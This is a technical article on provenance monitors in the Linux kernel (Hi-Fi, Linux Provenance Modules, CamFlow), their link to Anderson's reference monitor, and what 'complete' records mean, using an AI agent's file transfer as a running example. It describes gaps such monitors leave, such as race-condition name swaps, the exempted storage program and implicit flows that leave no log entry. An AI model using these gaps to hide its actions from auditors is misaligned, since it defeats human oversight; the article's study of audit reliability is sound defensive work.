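# Completeness guarantees of provenance capture built on the reference monitor

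## What a provenance monitor is and what it promises

A provenance monitor is a mechanism, usually inside a computer's operating system, that records which programs and data influenced which others. Its output, called a provenance record, is a log or graph of which processes read, wrote or created which objects, and in what order. Investigators read these records after a break-in, scientists use them to check where a result came from, and companies use them to show that they handled personal data lawfully.

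The term "provenance monitor" echoes "reference monitor", a concept that the computer-security consultant James P. Anderson set out in 1972. A reference monitor checks every access that a program attempts, and a provenance monitor is supposed to record just as thoroughly. Two research systems for Linux, Hi-Fi (2012) and Linux Provenance Modules (2015), are modeled on the reference monitor, and their developers say that both capture a complete record. Someone who later relies on that record, perhaps to establish what an AI agent did on a company's server, needs to know what "complete" covers and how anyone has checked it.

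*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, the 2015 paper by Bates, Tian and colleagues on Linux Provenance Modules, lists the kinds of question people should be able to answer from a provenance record: which processes and datasets produced a file, in what environment, and what else on the system derives from it. The record is usually a graph whose edges point backwards in time, from each object to whatever it came from. Every write to a file adds a new version of that file to the graph, so that no object ends up as its own ancestor.

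### Processes, the kernel and hooks

A process is a running program with its own memory. Under Linux, it normally cannot reach the disk, the network or another process's memory directly. Instead, it sends a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which does the work. Each request, such as to open a file, read from it or send bytes, is a system call.

Most data that move from one process to another pass through the kernel, which makes it the obvious place to record provenance. The alternative is to rely on programs to record their own. *Linux Provenance Modules* (Bates, Butler and Moyer, 2014) gives the example of SProv, a library that programs had to call in place of the standard input and output functions. A malicious user could forge SProv's records without administrator rights.

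Several early kernel recorders intercepted system calls. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) explains that this leaves gaps because the kernel also carries out operations of its own without system calls. When someone runs a PHP script, for instance, the kernel itself starts the interpreter. Hi-Fi therefore uses Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework that calls a security module at fixed points in the kernel, known as hooks, just before an operation on a file, socket, message queue or other kernel object. The designers of LSM meant the hooks for access control, so a module can inspect the operation and refuse it. Hi-Fi's module uses them to log the operation.

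Pohly and colleagues treat each process as a black box, so the record contains its inputs and outputs but not what the program did in between.

A small case makes this concrete. Take an agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell. Someone asks it for a summary of a company's customers. The agent starts a shell, and the shell runs a Python script. The script reads customers.csv, writes report.txt, then opens the finished report and sends it to a server. In a simplified version of Hi-Fi's log format, the record could look like this:

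```
1  [a1]  exec   /bin/bash                    parent: agent
2  [a2]  exec   /usr/bin/python3 report.py   parent: a1
3  [a2]  read   /data/customers.csv
4  [a2]  write  /data/report.txt
5  [a2]  read   /data/report.txt
6  [a2]  send   socket 7f
```

The label in square brackets identifies the process. An investigator can trace the network message in entry 6 back to process a2, then to the two files a2 had read, and through the shell to the agent. She can conclude that customer data may have left the machine and that the agent set the transfer in motion. She can't be certain the data left because the script is a black box, and no entry shows what it did with the customer file after reading it.

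### Anderson's reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to run their own programs on it. The danger he had in mind was a legitimate user with a malicious program. His answer was to validate every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson kept "reference monitor" for the concept and called the hardware and software that implement it the reference validation mechanism. Later writers mostly use the first term for both. He made three demands of the mechanism:

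- It must be tamper proof, since a user who can alter the mechanism can defeat it.
- The system must always invoke it. If checking stops for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they have to be tamper proof and open to analysis themselves.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the mechanism works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

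The requirement that the system always invoke the mechanism is now called complete mediation. Anderson showed how it interacts with the requirement that the mechanism be small, using the HIS 635, a Honeywell machine of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs had to call on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. If GCOS III itself is counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

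The Air Force had some experience with "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Anderson wrote that when a team fails, all anyone can say is that the security state of the system is unknown. Likewise, passing every test so far does not show that a provenance recorder is complete.

Anderson assumed three things that the reference monitor concept does not cover: that the system identifies its users correctly, that someone guards the building, the storage media and the communication lines, and that the hardware works.

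### From checking to recording

McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2010) applied the reference monitor to provenance in a short position paper, *Towards a Secure and Efficient System for End-to-End Provenance*. They observed that the designers of existing systems had largely assumed that a machine could be trusted to report its own history and that no attacker had compromised it. Their proposed "provenance monitor" would have to earn that trust by meeting Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. They considered putting it in the kernel or on separate hardware, such as a secure co-processor or an intelligent disk controller.

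Under their version of complete mediation, unlike Anderson's, the monitor should mediate all provenance-relevant operations, "whatever these may be for a given application". They note that a record of the queries is enough for some database applications. A monitor can therefore be complete for one list of operations and miss most of what another user cares about. A claim of completeness has no definite meaning unless it specifies which operations it covers.

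Hi-Fi covers files, program starts, communication between processes and network traffic. Pohly and colleagues call its goal fidelity, meaning that the record is complete and faithful to actual events. A missing entry can break the record of a real flow of information, and a spurious one can wrongly implicate a process. They match Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor to these failures. Complete mediation ensures that every legitimate event appears, tamperproofness keeps false entries out, and a collector simple enough to verify gives confidence in both. They conclude that the three conditions together guarantee fidelity.

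If the agent's record lacked entry 3, the read of customers.csv, the other five lines would still plausibly show a script writing a report and sending it somewhere. But nobody could tell from them whether customer data had left the machine, or see any reason to ask. If entry 1 were missing instead, the record would still show the path of the data but not the link from the shell to the agent, so a reader couldn't tell whether the agent or an employee made the transfer. *Towards A Usable Provenance Reference Monitor*, a conference poster by Bates and Butler, gives a case with higher stakes, in which a harmless-looking file, public.txt, is a renamed copy of the file where Linux stores its passwords. Only the entry for the copying step connects the two files.

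Spurious links are harder to rule out than the argument for fidelity suggests. Tamperproofness keeps invented entries out of the log, but genuine entries can still imply a flow that did not happen. This is called a false dependency, and it can arise without an attacker. Suppose the script had read customers.csv, discarded the contents and written a report from other data already in its memory. The log would contain the same six entries, all true, but they would wrongly imply that data from customers.csv reached the network. Bates, Tian and colleagues met this problem with mogrify, a batch image converter, when it read a.png and b.png and wrote a.jpg and b.jpg. Observing from the kernel, they had to assume that each output came from both inputs. They got the correct pairs only by modifying mogrify to report them.

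The requirement that the mechanism be small is also hard to meet on Linux. Hi-Fi's original code was 1,566 lines, short enough for a reviewer to read in full. But any module in the Linux kernel has unrestricted access to kernel memory, and Bates, Tian and colleagues accept that they cannot protect a provenance monitor from the rest of the kernel. They therefore have to include the whole kernel in the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. The kernel is many times the size of GCOS III, which Anderson considered too big, so his objection also applies here if the whole kernel counts as the mechanism.

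### Observing and mediating

In their 2014 report, Bates and colleagues argued that complete mediation is the wrong standard for provenance because a recorder has no obvious need to block anything. They proposed "complete observation" instead, which requires the monitor to observe every flow but not to control any. They also had a practical reason: two mechanisms on one machine cannot both have complete mediation, and Hi-Fi occupied the place in the kernel that an access-control module such as SELinux would otherwise fill. An administrator who wanted provenance records had to give up that module's protection or patch the kernel to run both.

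*The Case for Provenance as a First Class Citizen*, a poster by Bates, Butler and Moyer from the same year, describes complete observation as a subset of complete mediation. This is right as a statement about power, because a mechanism that can stop every access must be invoked at every access, while a mechanism that only records accesses may be unable to stop any. But hooks that are good enough for access control are not necessarily good enough for a record. Hi-Fi had this problem with network messages. The LSM hook for receiving a message runs before the process tries to receive it, which is the right time to refuse access but too early for a log. The hook may run before the matching send has happened, which puts the log entries in the wrong order. Pohly and colleagues had to add a hook that runs after the message arrives.

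The change of standard also affects what the record contains. Linux Provenance Modules records an operation only after the security check has allowed it. If the agent's script had first tried to open a salary file and the kernel had refused, the provenance record would not include the attempt. Bates, Tian and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a refused access moves no data and the access-control system has its own log for refusals. That is reasonable for tracing data, but less so for an investigator who wants to know what the agent was trying to do. If the monitor cannot generate provenance for an operation that the security check has allowed, it blocks the operation.

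The terminology never became consistent. The 2015 paper returned to "complete mediation", but used it to mean a record that describes system activity without gaps. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (Alam and Wang, 2021) lists mediation among the properties that a good provenance system should have. To defend their claim, Bates, Tian and colleagues argue that a hook lies on every path to a sensitive operation, and conclude that the system is "capable of collecting complete provenance". Being able to collect an entry does not guarantee that it is saved to disk, since in both Hi-Fi and Linux Provenance Modules each entry still has to pass through a buffer to a separate program that stores it. Even with a complete log, an investigator may be unable to work out where the data went.

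"Complete" can mean any of three things. Hook coverage means every operation the monitor is meant to record passes through a hook. Flow completeness means an investigator can use the record to infer every actual flow of information between objects. Delivery completeness means every event generated at a hook reaches storage.

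## How Hi-Fi and Linux Provenance Modules observe the kernel

The Lineage File System, the first general-purpose provenance recorder for Linux, used a modified kernel to intercept certain system calls and write an entry describing each one. Later recorders covered more calls. Pohly and colleagues counted ten for PASSv2 and around seventy-five for Forensix, out of the several hundred that Linux offers.

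This approach misses the kernel's own actions, and it can also record a program's calls incorrectly. To open a file, a program stores the file's name in its own memory and passes the kernel the name's address. Suppose the recorder reads and logs the name /tmp/notes.txt. Before the kernel copies the name, a second thread of the same program (a strand of execution that shares the program's memory) overwrites it with /data/customers.csv. The kernel then opens the customer file, but the log shows notes.txt.

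The designers of LSM cited races among their reasons for not relying on system-call interception. They also warned that an interceptor may have to duplicate kernel code and may lack the context it needs for a security decision. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) add in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* that several calls can do nearly the same thing, which is a difficulty for recorders in particular. On Linux, for example, read reads a file from the current position, while pread64 reads from a position the program chooses. A recorder of system calls has to handle both and describe them consistently.

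Story Book, another early system, recorded provenance in the file-system layer instead. The kernel's own file accesses also pass through that layer, so Story Book could capture all file activity, but it could not observe the whole system.

LSM hooks are deeper in the kernel, next to the objects. When a program opens a file, the hook runs after the kernel has copied the name and found the file. The security module therefore receives the file itself, and changing the name in the program's memory no longer has any effect. One hook covers reads and writes of open files, whether a program or the kernel requests them.

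### Hi-Fi's hooks

Hi-Fi generates its entries from 25 hooks. Pohly and colleagues list them by the kernel object they concern:

| Kernel object | Hooks | What Hi-Fi records |
|---|---|---|
| Inode (the kernel's structure for a file) | 8 | creating and deleting files, changing names and attributes, reading symbolic links, permission checks |
| Open file | 2 | reads and writes, mapping a file into memory |
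| Program | 2 | program starts, with arguments and environment |
| Credentials | 4 | creating and discarding the structure that holds a process's user and group, changes of user |
| Socket | 6 | messages between processes, on one machine or across a network |
| Message queue | 2 | sending and receiving |
| Shared memory | 1 | attaching a segment |

For mapped files and shared memory, Hi-Fi records only that a process gained access, because the individual reads and writes that follow are not visible to the kernel.

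LSM had about 170 hooks in all. In their 2014 report, Bates and colleagues suggested that Hi-Fi's narrower selection might make it unsuitable for analysing malware. The number of hooks alone doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show which ones concern the movement of data. But Hi-Fi's list has at least one gap, since it contains no hook for semaphores. A semaphore is a counter that several processes can read and change, usually to coordinate their work, so it can carry a small amount of information from one to another.

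### Identifying the objects

To follow data from one entry to the next, an investigator must know when two entries refer to the same object. Hi-Fi identifies a file by combining its inode number, which is unique within its file system, with an identifier for the file system. The combination stays the same after a restart or when someone moves a USB drive to another computer. Pipes, which carry data from one process to another, also have inodes, so Hi-Fi identifies them the same way.

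Hi-Fi identifies processes by their credentials, because the kernel's own actions also have credentials but do not belong to any ordinary process. When a process changes user, for instance when someone logs in, the kernel gives it new credentials, so one process can appear in the log under several labels. Hi-Fi also reuses labels. After the process labelled a2 in the agent's record ends, a2 may refer to something else, and an investigator has to use the entries for creating and discarding credentials to tell the two apart.

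Each time the machine boots, Hi-Fi generates a random identifier and writes it to the log to distinguish entries from different sessions. It combines this identifier with a counter to label network messages. Hi-Fi never reuses these labels, because a message can remain in transit for an arbitrarily long time.

### Three new hooks for network messages

Twenty-two of the 25 hooks came with LSM. Pohly and colleagues added the other three, all for sockets. One is the hook for received messages that keeps the log in the right order.

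The other two deal with UDP, a network protocol that sends data in separate messages called datagrams. Most LSM socket hooks apply to a whole socket and cannot distinguish one datagram from another. The only exception runs when a datagram reaches the machine, but it cannot identify the process that will read the datagram because the kernel is not acting on that process's behalf at the time.

Several processes can add data to the same datagram before it leaves, and several can read the same one when it arrives. Hi-Fi's second new hook runs each time a process adds data to an outgoing datagram, and its third runs each time a process takes a datagram from the receiving queue.

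When two machines that exchange data both run Hi-Fi, their logs can be joined. The sender chooses an identifier for the queue that will receive the data and places it in an optional field of the packet header. Both machines log this identifier. Data from a machine without Hi-Fi appears as coming from an "unknown" source. Pohly and colleagues implemented this scheme for TCP and UDP, and expected similar techniques to work for other protocols.

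### Startup, shutdown and the recorder itself

Linux starts its security modules before it sets up the file-system layer that Hi-Fi's log buffer depends on. Hi-Fi therefore keeps the first entries in a temporary buffer until the log buffer exists. A temporary buffer of one kilobyte was enough on the developers' machine.

Shutdown creates the reverse problem, because Linux ends processes in no particular order and the program that stores Hi-Fi's entries may stop while others are still active. Pohly and colleagues changed the shutdown script to start the storage program again after every other process has ended, just before the file systems close. The program saves whatever remains in the buffer and exits.

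Early versions of Hi-Fi also produced a constant stream of entries on an idle machine. The storage program was reading the log, each read triggered a hook, and the hook added an entry for the program to read. Hi-Fi stops this loop by marking the program as "provenance-opaque" and recording only the significant changes it makes to the file system. Any process the storage program starts inherits the mark. Exempting the program from recording altogether would have left any file it created or moved out of the file system's history. The limited recording still leaves a deliberate gap. If an attacker took over the storage program and used it to read a file and send it elsewhere, Hi-Fi would not log the transfer.

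Files that existed before Hi-Fi was installed have no creation entry. Starting with an empty disk does not help, because the tool that creates a file system writes directly to the disk device without generating the usual entries. Pohly and colleagues wrote a utility called pbang, short for "provenance Big Bang", that goes through every directory and writes entries for each file's creation, attributes and names. This gives the investigator a complete initial inventory of files, but it doesn't show where their contents came from.

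### Tests with malware

Pohly and colleagues tested Hi-Fi on three virtual machines on one network. They wrote a tool that generated malware with behaviours taken from Symantec's descriptions of real Linux malware. In each test, they launched the malware from machine A, infected machine B through an insecure network service, and let the malware spread from B to machine C. They then examined the logs of all three machines.

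The malware changed startup scripts, replaced system programs and scheduled jobs. In one test it planted a file that the compiler would include in programs later built on the machine. In others it created an account with administrator rights, opened a remote shell, or read the password file and sent it to the attacker. The team also simulated a complete worm, Adore, from downloading its code to infecting the next machine. Every behaviour left traces in the log, and the team could find each one by filtering for the vulnerable service and its descendant processes, then reading the entries.

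This is good evidence that Hi-Fi captures common kinds of attack, but weaker evidence that its record is complete. The team knew which service the attacker had used and what the malware would do, and none of the malware they describe tried to avoid the recorder. They also don't report checking the log against an independent list of what happened on the machines. If Hi-Fi had missed an event nobody was looking for, the tests would probably not have revealed it.

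Recording added little time. Compiling the Linux kernel took 110 seconds with Hi-Fi and 107 without, an overhead of 2.8%. Reading a file took 6.2% longer and starting a program 3.2% longer, while most other system calls stayed within about 1% of their usual time. PostMark, a benchmark that simulates a mail server, completed 2,083 transactions per second with or without Hi-Fi.

### A second set of hooks

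Bates and colleagues wanted a recorder to run alongside an access-control module such as SELinux. They considered an experimental patch that combined several security modules, but there was no standard for handling conflicting decisions between modules. They also wanted to record operations only after the access-control module had allowed them. So Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) adds its own hooks, one directly after each LSM authorization hook.

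Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) has over 170 hooks. The counts in the 2014 report add up to 177, including 38 for inodes, 35 for sockets, 30 for processes and 19 for semaphores. LPM also includes Hi-Fi's extra hook for received messages.

These numbers show where LPM can record, but a hook does nothing until a module uses it. Provmon, the main module that Bates and colleagues evaluated in 2015, is a port of Hi-Fi with some additions. So although LPM has seven times as many hooks as Hi-Fi, Provmon does not necessarily record seven times as much.

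One addition was a version number for each file. Hi-Fi did not track versions, so it was sometimes unclear what a file had contained when a process read it. The storage program could not reliably determine this later because of races between events in the kernel.

Provmon also records the address and port of the remote machine. Hi-Fi left them out because a malicious machine can forge them. The last entry in the agent's record shows data going to "socket 7f". An investigator with only Hi-Fi might never learn which server that was. Bates and colleagues found that they could not interpret Hi-Fi's network identifiers without the addresses.

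### One file open, step by step

Suppose that the agent's Python script opens customers.csv on a machine with both SELinux and LPM:

1. The script makes a system call asking the kernel to open /data/customers.csv.
2. The kernel looks up the file's inode. To get there it has to search the directories along the path, and Provmon makes entries for the permission checks this involves.
3. The kernel checks for errors and then applies the ordinary file permissions, which depend on the file's owner and group.
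4. The kernel calls the LSM hook. SELinux compares the request with its policy and allows or refuses it.
5. If SELinux allows the request, the kernel calls the LPM hook. Provmon makes an entry and reports whether it succeeded.
6. If it did, the kernel opens the file.

When the script goes on to read the contents, the kernel calls a further pair of hooks.

LPM does not record refused attempts because the kernel stops before step 5. SELinux's own log misses some of these attempts too, because a request that fails at step 3 never reaches SELinux. If the ordinary file permissions had stopped the script from opening the salary file, neither log would show that it had tried.

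The order can also produce an entry for something that did not happen, because an operation may still fail after LPM has recorded it. The 2014 report prints the kernel code for listing a directory, which calls the LPM hook before locking the directory and checking that nobody has deleted it. If either step fails, the program receives no listing, but a module may already have logged a read.

### Refusing what cannot be recorded

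LPM's hooks return an error when a provenance module cannot make an entry, for example when there is no memory left, and the kernel is then supposed to refuse the operation. If the kernel carried on, the operation would be missing from the record. Bates and colleagues therefore dropped their first idea, which was for the hooks to return no result so that a module could never interfere with the kernel's work.

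An attacker who exhausts the machine's resources can therefore halt it. Bates and colleagues accept that outcome because the record stays accurate. The trade-off may look less attractive for a hospital or a payment system, since the whole machine fails if the recorder does.

The code in the 2014 report does not fully implement the rule. In the directory example, the kernel calls the LPM hook but ignores the result, so a failure would not stop the listing. A sample function for message queues writes its entry to the buffer and reports success without checking that the write worked. Both examples come from an early version, and the 2015 design includes the check. Still, the guarantee holds only if each of the roughly 170 places that call a hook acts on the result and every function in the module reports its failures.

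### What LPM costs

Provmon increased the time to compile the kernel from 598 to 614 seconds, or 2.7%, and generated 3.7 GB of raw entries during the compilation. The overhead on PostMark was 7.5%. For BLAST, a benchmark based on searches of biological sequences, the paper reports an overhead of 4.8%, but the times printed beside it, 376 and 390 seconds, give 3.7%.

Individual system calls slowed down much more. Asking for a file's status took 78% longer, and opening and closing a file took 42% longer, largely because of the entries for directories along the path. These entries add about 1.5 microseconds each time.

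An attacker on the network can remove or alter the identifiers that Hi-Fi puts in packets, so Provmon replaces them with digital signatures. In a test of traffic within one machine, the signatures reduced the speed from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second. Signing only every tenth packet raised it to about 1,600. An administrator can also use Hi-Fi's identifiers instead, which add almost no overhead but don't protect against such an attacker.

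### CamFlow

Bates and colleagues wrote LPM for a version of Linux that was already old, and nobody moved it to a newer one. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on LPM or the earlier PASS, eventually declared both systems' code unmaintainable. Their replacement, CamFlow, is an ordinary LSM module. It changed 9 existing kernel files, compared with 74 for LPM and 87 for PASS, and the team moved it through several kernel versions with a few hours' work.

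This was possible because LSM had changed. In the original design (Wright 2002), modules could share the framework, but the first one loaded controlled every decision and had to call the others itself. By the time of CamFlow, Linux could call several modules in a fixed order. Pasquier and colleagues put CamFlow last so that, like LPM, it does not record operations that another module has refused.

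Running CamFlow alongside SELinux still required a small change to the kernel. Both modules need to attach their own data to kernel objects, but the kernel had room for only one module's data, so CamFlow added a second pointer. Later versions also add some hooks, after other researchers found that LSM's hooks, which were placed for access control, could miss information flows.

For network traffic, CamFlow builds an identifier from information that packets already carry, such as addresses, ports and sequence numbers, so it doesn't have to alter the packets. If a router rewrites the addresses on the way, the sending and receiving machines' records may not match, and an investigator then has to compare contents or timing.

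Hi-Fi and LPM produced a list of events in the kernel, and a program outside the kernel turned the list into a graph. A larger change came in 2018, when *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues) moved graph construction into the kernel, at the point of capture. This lets CamFlow put events in order without having to reconstruct the kernel's state afterwards.

CamFlow keeps the graph free of cycles by creating a new version of an object whenever the object receives information after sending some. The agent's script reads customers.csv, writes report.txt and then reads report.txt. Without versions, the script and the report would each be an ancestor of the other. In CamFlow's graph, the first version of the script writes the report. Reading the report creates a second version of the script, which sends the data to the server.

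CamFlow publishes all the links into a node before any link out of it, so a query can follow data while the system is running. LPM's developers had built an application that searched the stored graph for sensitive ancestors before allowing a file transfer. On a graph of 6.5 million nodes, the slowest search took 21 milliseconds, and the time would grow with the graph. With CamFlow, a query can attach a label such as "confidential" to a file, pass it along each new link and check for it when data reaches a socket. The check takes the same time however long the history is, and if the query runs inside the kernel, it can stop the transfer. This depends on the links appearing in the right order, which Pasquier and colleagues assumed but had not yet proved.

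CamFlow also records individual threads, which its developers say no earlier whole-system recorder had done. A web server may handle each customer in a separate thread. If the record treats the server as a single process, everything any thread has read appears to influence everything any thread sends afterwards. CamFlow shows which thread read a file and which one sent a message. But threads of one process can also exchange data through shared memory without a system call, and CamFlow assumes that they do. So the record can still show one customer's data reaching another customer's thread when it did not.

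With these changes, CamFlow added 2% to the time for compiling a kernel and 14% to Postmark. The results differ because a kernel build spends only about 10% of its time in the kernel, while Postmark spends 85% there and makes 253,000 system calls per second. The figures for the three systems are hard to compare directly because the machines and kernel versions differ. The overheads of 2% to 3% that all three teams report come from compiling, which is mostly computation. Programs that constantly use files or the network can slow down considerably more. In the 2017 tests, one operation on the Redis database lost 22% of its speed.

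## What it means for a record of information flow to be complete

An investigator usually wants to know whether information from one object reached another. Hi-Fi, LPM and CamFlow log only operations, so she has to infer the answer from the log entries.

Two sets make it possible to measure how good her inferences are. Let F be the set of pairs (x, y) such that information from object x reached object y while the system was running. Let R be the record, and let D(R) be the set of pairs that a reader may infer from it. The record has flow completeness if D(R) contains every pair in F:

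F ⊆ D(R)

Its precision is the share of the inferred pairs that are real:

precision = |F ∩ D(R)| / |D(R)|

The false dependencies are the pairs that are in D(R) but not in F.

Both measures depend on the entries and on how the reader draws inferences from them. For example, a reader who ignores the order of entries might conclude that a file influenced something the process had written before opening that file.

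Completeness on its own is easy to achieve. On a machine with 1,000 objects and 2,000 real flows between them, a reader who assumes that every object influenced every other infers 999,000 flows and misses none, but only 0.2% of them are real. She could infer the same flows from an empty log. Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007) discuss the same problem for database queries in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*. They point out that labelling every part of a query's result with every part of its input is correct by their definition but reveals nothing about what the query does.

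### The black-box assumption

Because kernel recorders treat a process as a black box, a reader normally assumes that each of its outputs depends on all its earlier inputs. Suppose a process reads a.csv, b.csv and c.csv and then writes p.txt and q.txt. In fact it computes p.txt from a.csv alone and q.txt from b.csv alone, and makes no use of c.csv. Leaving aside the process itself, the two sets are:

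```
F    = { (a, p), (b, q) }
D(R) = { (a, p), (a, q), (b, p), (b, q), (c, p), (c, q) }
```

The record is complete because both real pairs are in D(R). Its precision is 2/6, or 33%. If the process had written p.txt before opening b.csv and c.csv, the reader could have ruled out (b, p) and (c, p), and the precision would have been 50%.

Precision falls as a process handles more files. If a converter reads n images and then writes n copies, a reader of the record infers n² input-output pairs, of which only n are real, so precision is 1/n. If the converter finishes each image before opening the next, the reader infers n(n + 1)/2 pairs and precision is 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 images, precision is 0.1% in the first case and 0.2% in the second, so knowing the order helps only a little.

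Long-running programs, such as servers, accumulate inputs in the same way. *HADES* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks across a company's network, calls the result "dependency explosion". Bates and colleagues give copy and paste as an example. Unless the windowing system reports provenance, LPM has to treat every file opened for reading as a source of whatever is on the clipboard. The errors also spread from one process to the next. If a second process reads p.txt and writes r.txt, the reader will trace r.txt back to all three of the original files, although only a.csv contributed to it.

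*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, concludes that only finer-grained capture solves the problem fundamentally. One such technique splits a long-running process into units, such as one per request, and links each output only to inputs in the same unit. Other methods keep the coarse record and rank its links afterwards. Some score each link by how often similar events have happened, assuming that an attack always involves unusual ones. Either approach can gain precision but lose completeness, because two units may exchange data in memory and an attacker may use only common operations.

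The modified mogrify from Bates and colleagues' image-conversion test shows the same trade-off. LPM's recorder adds the links that mogrify reports to the graph but keeps the ones it inferred from the kernel. A reader who follows every link gets four pairs for the two images, two of them false. A reader who follows only mogrify's links gets just the two real pairs, but depends on mogrify to report every flow. The recorder accepts mogrify's reports only if the program's code matched a known fingerprint when it was loaded, and this check doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the program while it is running.

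### What counts as a flow

So far, F has relied on an intuitive idea of information "reaching" an object. Cheney and colleagues define this more precisely, saying that part of an output depends on part of an input if changing the input could change the output. In their example, a query averages the molecular weights of the proteins in each chemical reaction. Someone has entered one weight as −700, so one of the averages is negative. That average depends on the weights that went into it and on the ID numbers that the query used to match proteins to reactions. The query doesn't copy the IDs into the average, but a different ID would have brought in a different weight. The average doesn't depend on the proteins' names, because changing them wouldn't affect it.

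The formal definition gives each part of the input a colour and lets the query attach colours to its output. The colouring is dependency-correct if, whenever two inputs differ only in the parts with a given colour, the outputs also differ only in parts with that colour. This is flow completeness for a query, with the colours in the role of D(R).

Another of their examples is a function that returns y if x is 0, and x + 1 otherwise. When x is 5, the result is 6 whatever y is, so only x flows into the result. When x is 0, both x and y flow into it. A recorder that logs the function reading x and y and returning 6 would need information about what the function does with other values of y before it could leave y out.

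Even the program's code isn't always enough to determine exactly which inputs an output depends on. Cheney and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find the smallest correct colouring for every query, even though their query language is much simpler than a general programming language. They therefore used methods that never miss a dependency but may include false ones.

### Why one run is not enough

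A kernel recorder sees a program's reads and writes but not its code, so it cannot always tell whether information flowed from an input to an output. Suppose one program reads a secret bit and writes it to out.txt, while another reads the bit, ignores it and writes 1. If the bit is 1, each process reads a 1 and writes a 1, but information flowed from the secret to out.txt only in the first run. A reader who knows only the events must give the same answer for both runs, so she will either infer a false flow in the second or miss a real one in the first. Recording the contents of every read and write would not help, because the contents are also the same.

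In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved a related result about prevention. He considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it before it violates a policy, a class that includes reference monitors. These mechanisms can enforce only policies that each run satisfies or violates by itself, such as "never send a message after reading a file." They therefore cannot enforce a ban on information flowing from x to y, because whether there is a flow depends partly on the values y would take in other possible runs.

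Mechanisms that claim to prevent information flow therefore enforce a stricter policy. The rule against sending after reading stops a program from sending out what it read, but also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Under the black-box assumption, the reader of a record applies the same rule, linking the file to every message that Schneider's monitor would refuse.

Researchers commonly define the absence of a leak as noninterference, which *Provenance Traces* (2008) compares to Cheney and colleagues' standard for dependency. In its original form, it requires that removing everything done by users with access to secrets would leave what other users observe unchanged. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express this in terms of traces, where a trace is one run of the system written as a sequence of states. If T is the set of all traces the system can produce, noninterference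 requires that:

```
for every trace t in T, there is a trace t' in T such that
    t' contains no secret inputs, and
    t' has the same public inputs and outputs as t
```

Nobody can check this condition on t alone, because it requires another trace to exist. Clarkson and Schneider call such conditions hyperproperties. An ordinary trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by its set of traces.

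If a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs don't depend on it. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. Every run of the new system was already possible in the old one, yet the new system leaks. An investigator who sees a secret of 1 and an output of 1 can't tell which system produced them.

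Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty, but they did not claim that all such policies are, because information flow has no universally accepted definition. F therefore depends on the definition chosen, and a record that is complete under one definition can be incomplete under another.

### When nothing happens

Some flows leave no event to record. Suppose secret.txt contains a single bit and two programs run one after the other:

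```
program A:   if the bit in secret.txt is 1, create the file "flag"
program B:   if "flag" exists, write 1 to out.txt
             otherwise, write 0 to out.txt
```

When the bit is 1, the record contains entries for A reading secret.txt and creating flag, then for B finding flag and writing out.txt, so a reader can trace the path from secret.txt to out.txt. When the bit is 0, A reads secret.txt and creates nothing, and B finds no file and writes 0. The pair (secret.txt, out.txt) belongs to F in both runs, because out.txt always ends up containing the secret bit. But in the second run no entry connects A to B, so the pair is missing from D(R). The recorder logged every operation, but the absence of flag carried the information, and A performed no operation to convey it that a hook could have caught.

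A small change hides the flow in both runs. Suppose public.txt contains a 1 at the start, and B writes a 0 to it only if flag does not exist:

| | Secret bit is 1 | Secret bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | reads secret.txt, creates flag | reads secret.txt |
| Program B | finds flag, writes nothing | finds no flag, writes 0 to public.txt |
| public.txt afterwards | 1 | 0 |
| Break in the recorded path | between B and public.txt | between A and B |

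This is the file version of an attack that *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) describes for variables inside one program. The paper's simplest case is the line "if secret then public := 1", where the secret determines whether the program assigns the public value. Russo and Sabelfeld call this an implicit flow, as opposed to an explicit flow, in which the program copies the secret.

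"Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis" (Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) considers monitors that relabel variables as secret or public while the program runs, but examine only the instructions it executes. The paper proves that such a monitor can't both prevent every leak and accept every program that a standard analysis of the code certifies as safe. A hybrid monitor, which also analyses the code the program skipped, can do both.

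A kernel recorder can't examine the code a program skipped, because it treats programs as black boxes. To cover the missing flows, a reader would have to link secret.txt to every object A could have written but didn't, and then do the same for B. For programs running under an ordinary user's account, that could mean thousands of files, and the result would come close to linking everything to everything. Strict access rules would reduce the number of links, because A can't signal by not writing to a file if it never had permission to write to it.

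### Logs that match a specification

Completeness is easier to define, and to achieve, if the standard is a list of events instead of F. Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2016), in *Correct Audit Logging*, developed a theory of this kind. Its central idea is a logging specification, a function LS that takes a trace t and returns the information that ought to be in the log. If X and Y are pieces of information, X ≤ Y means that Y contains at least as much as X. A log L is then:

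- sound if L ≤ LS(t), meaning that it contains nothing beyond what the specification calls for
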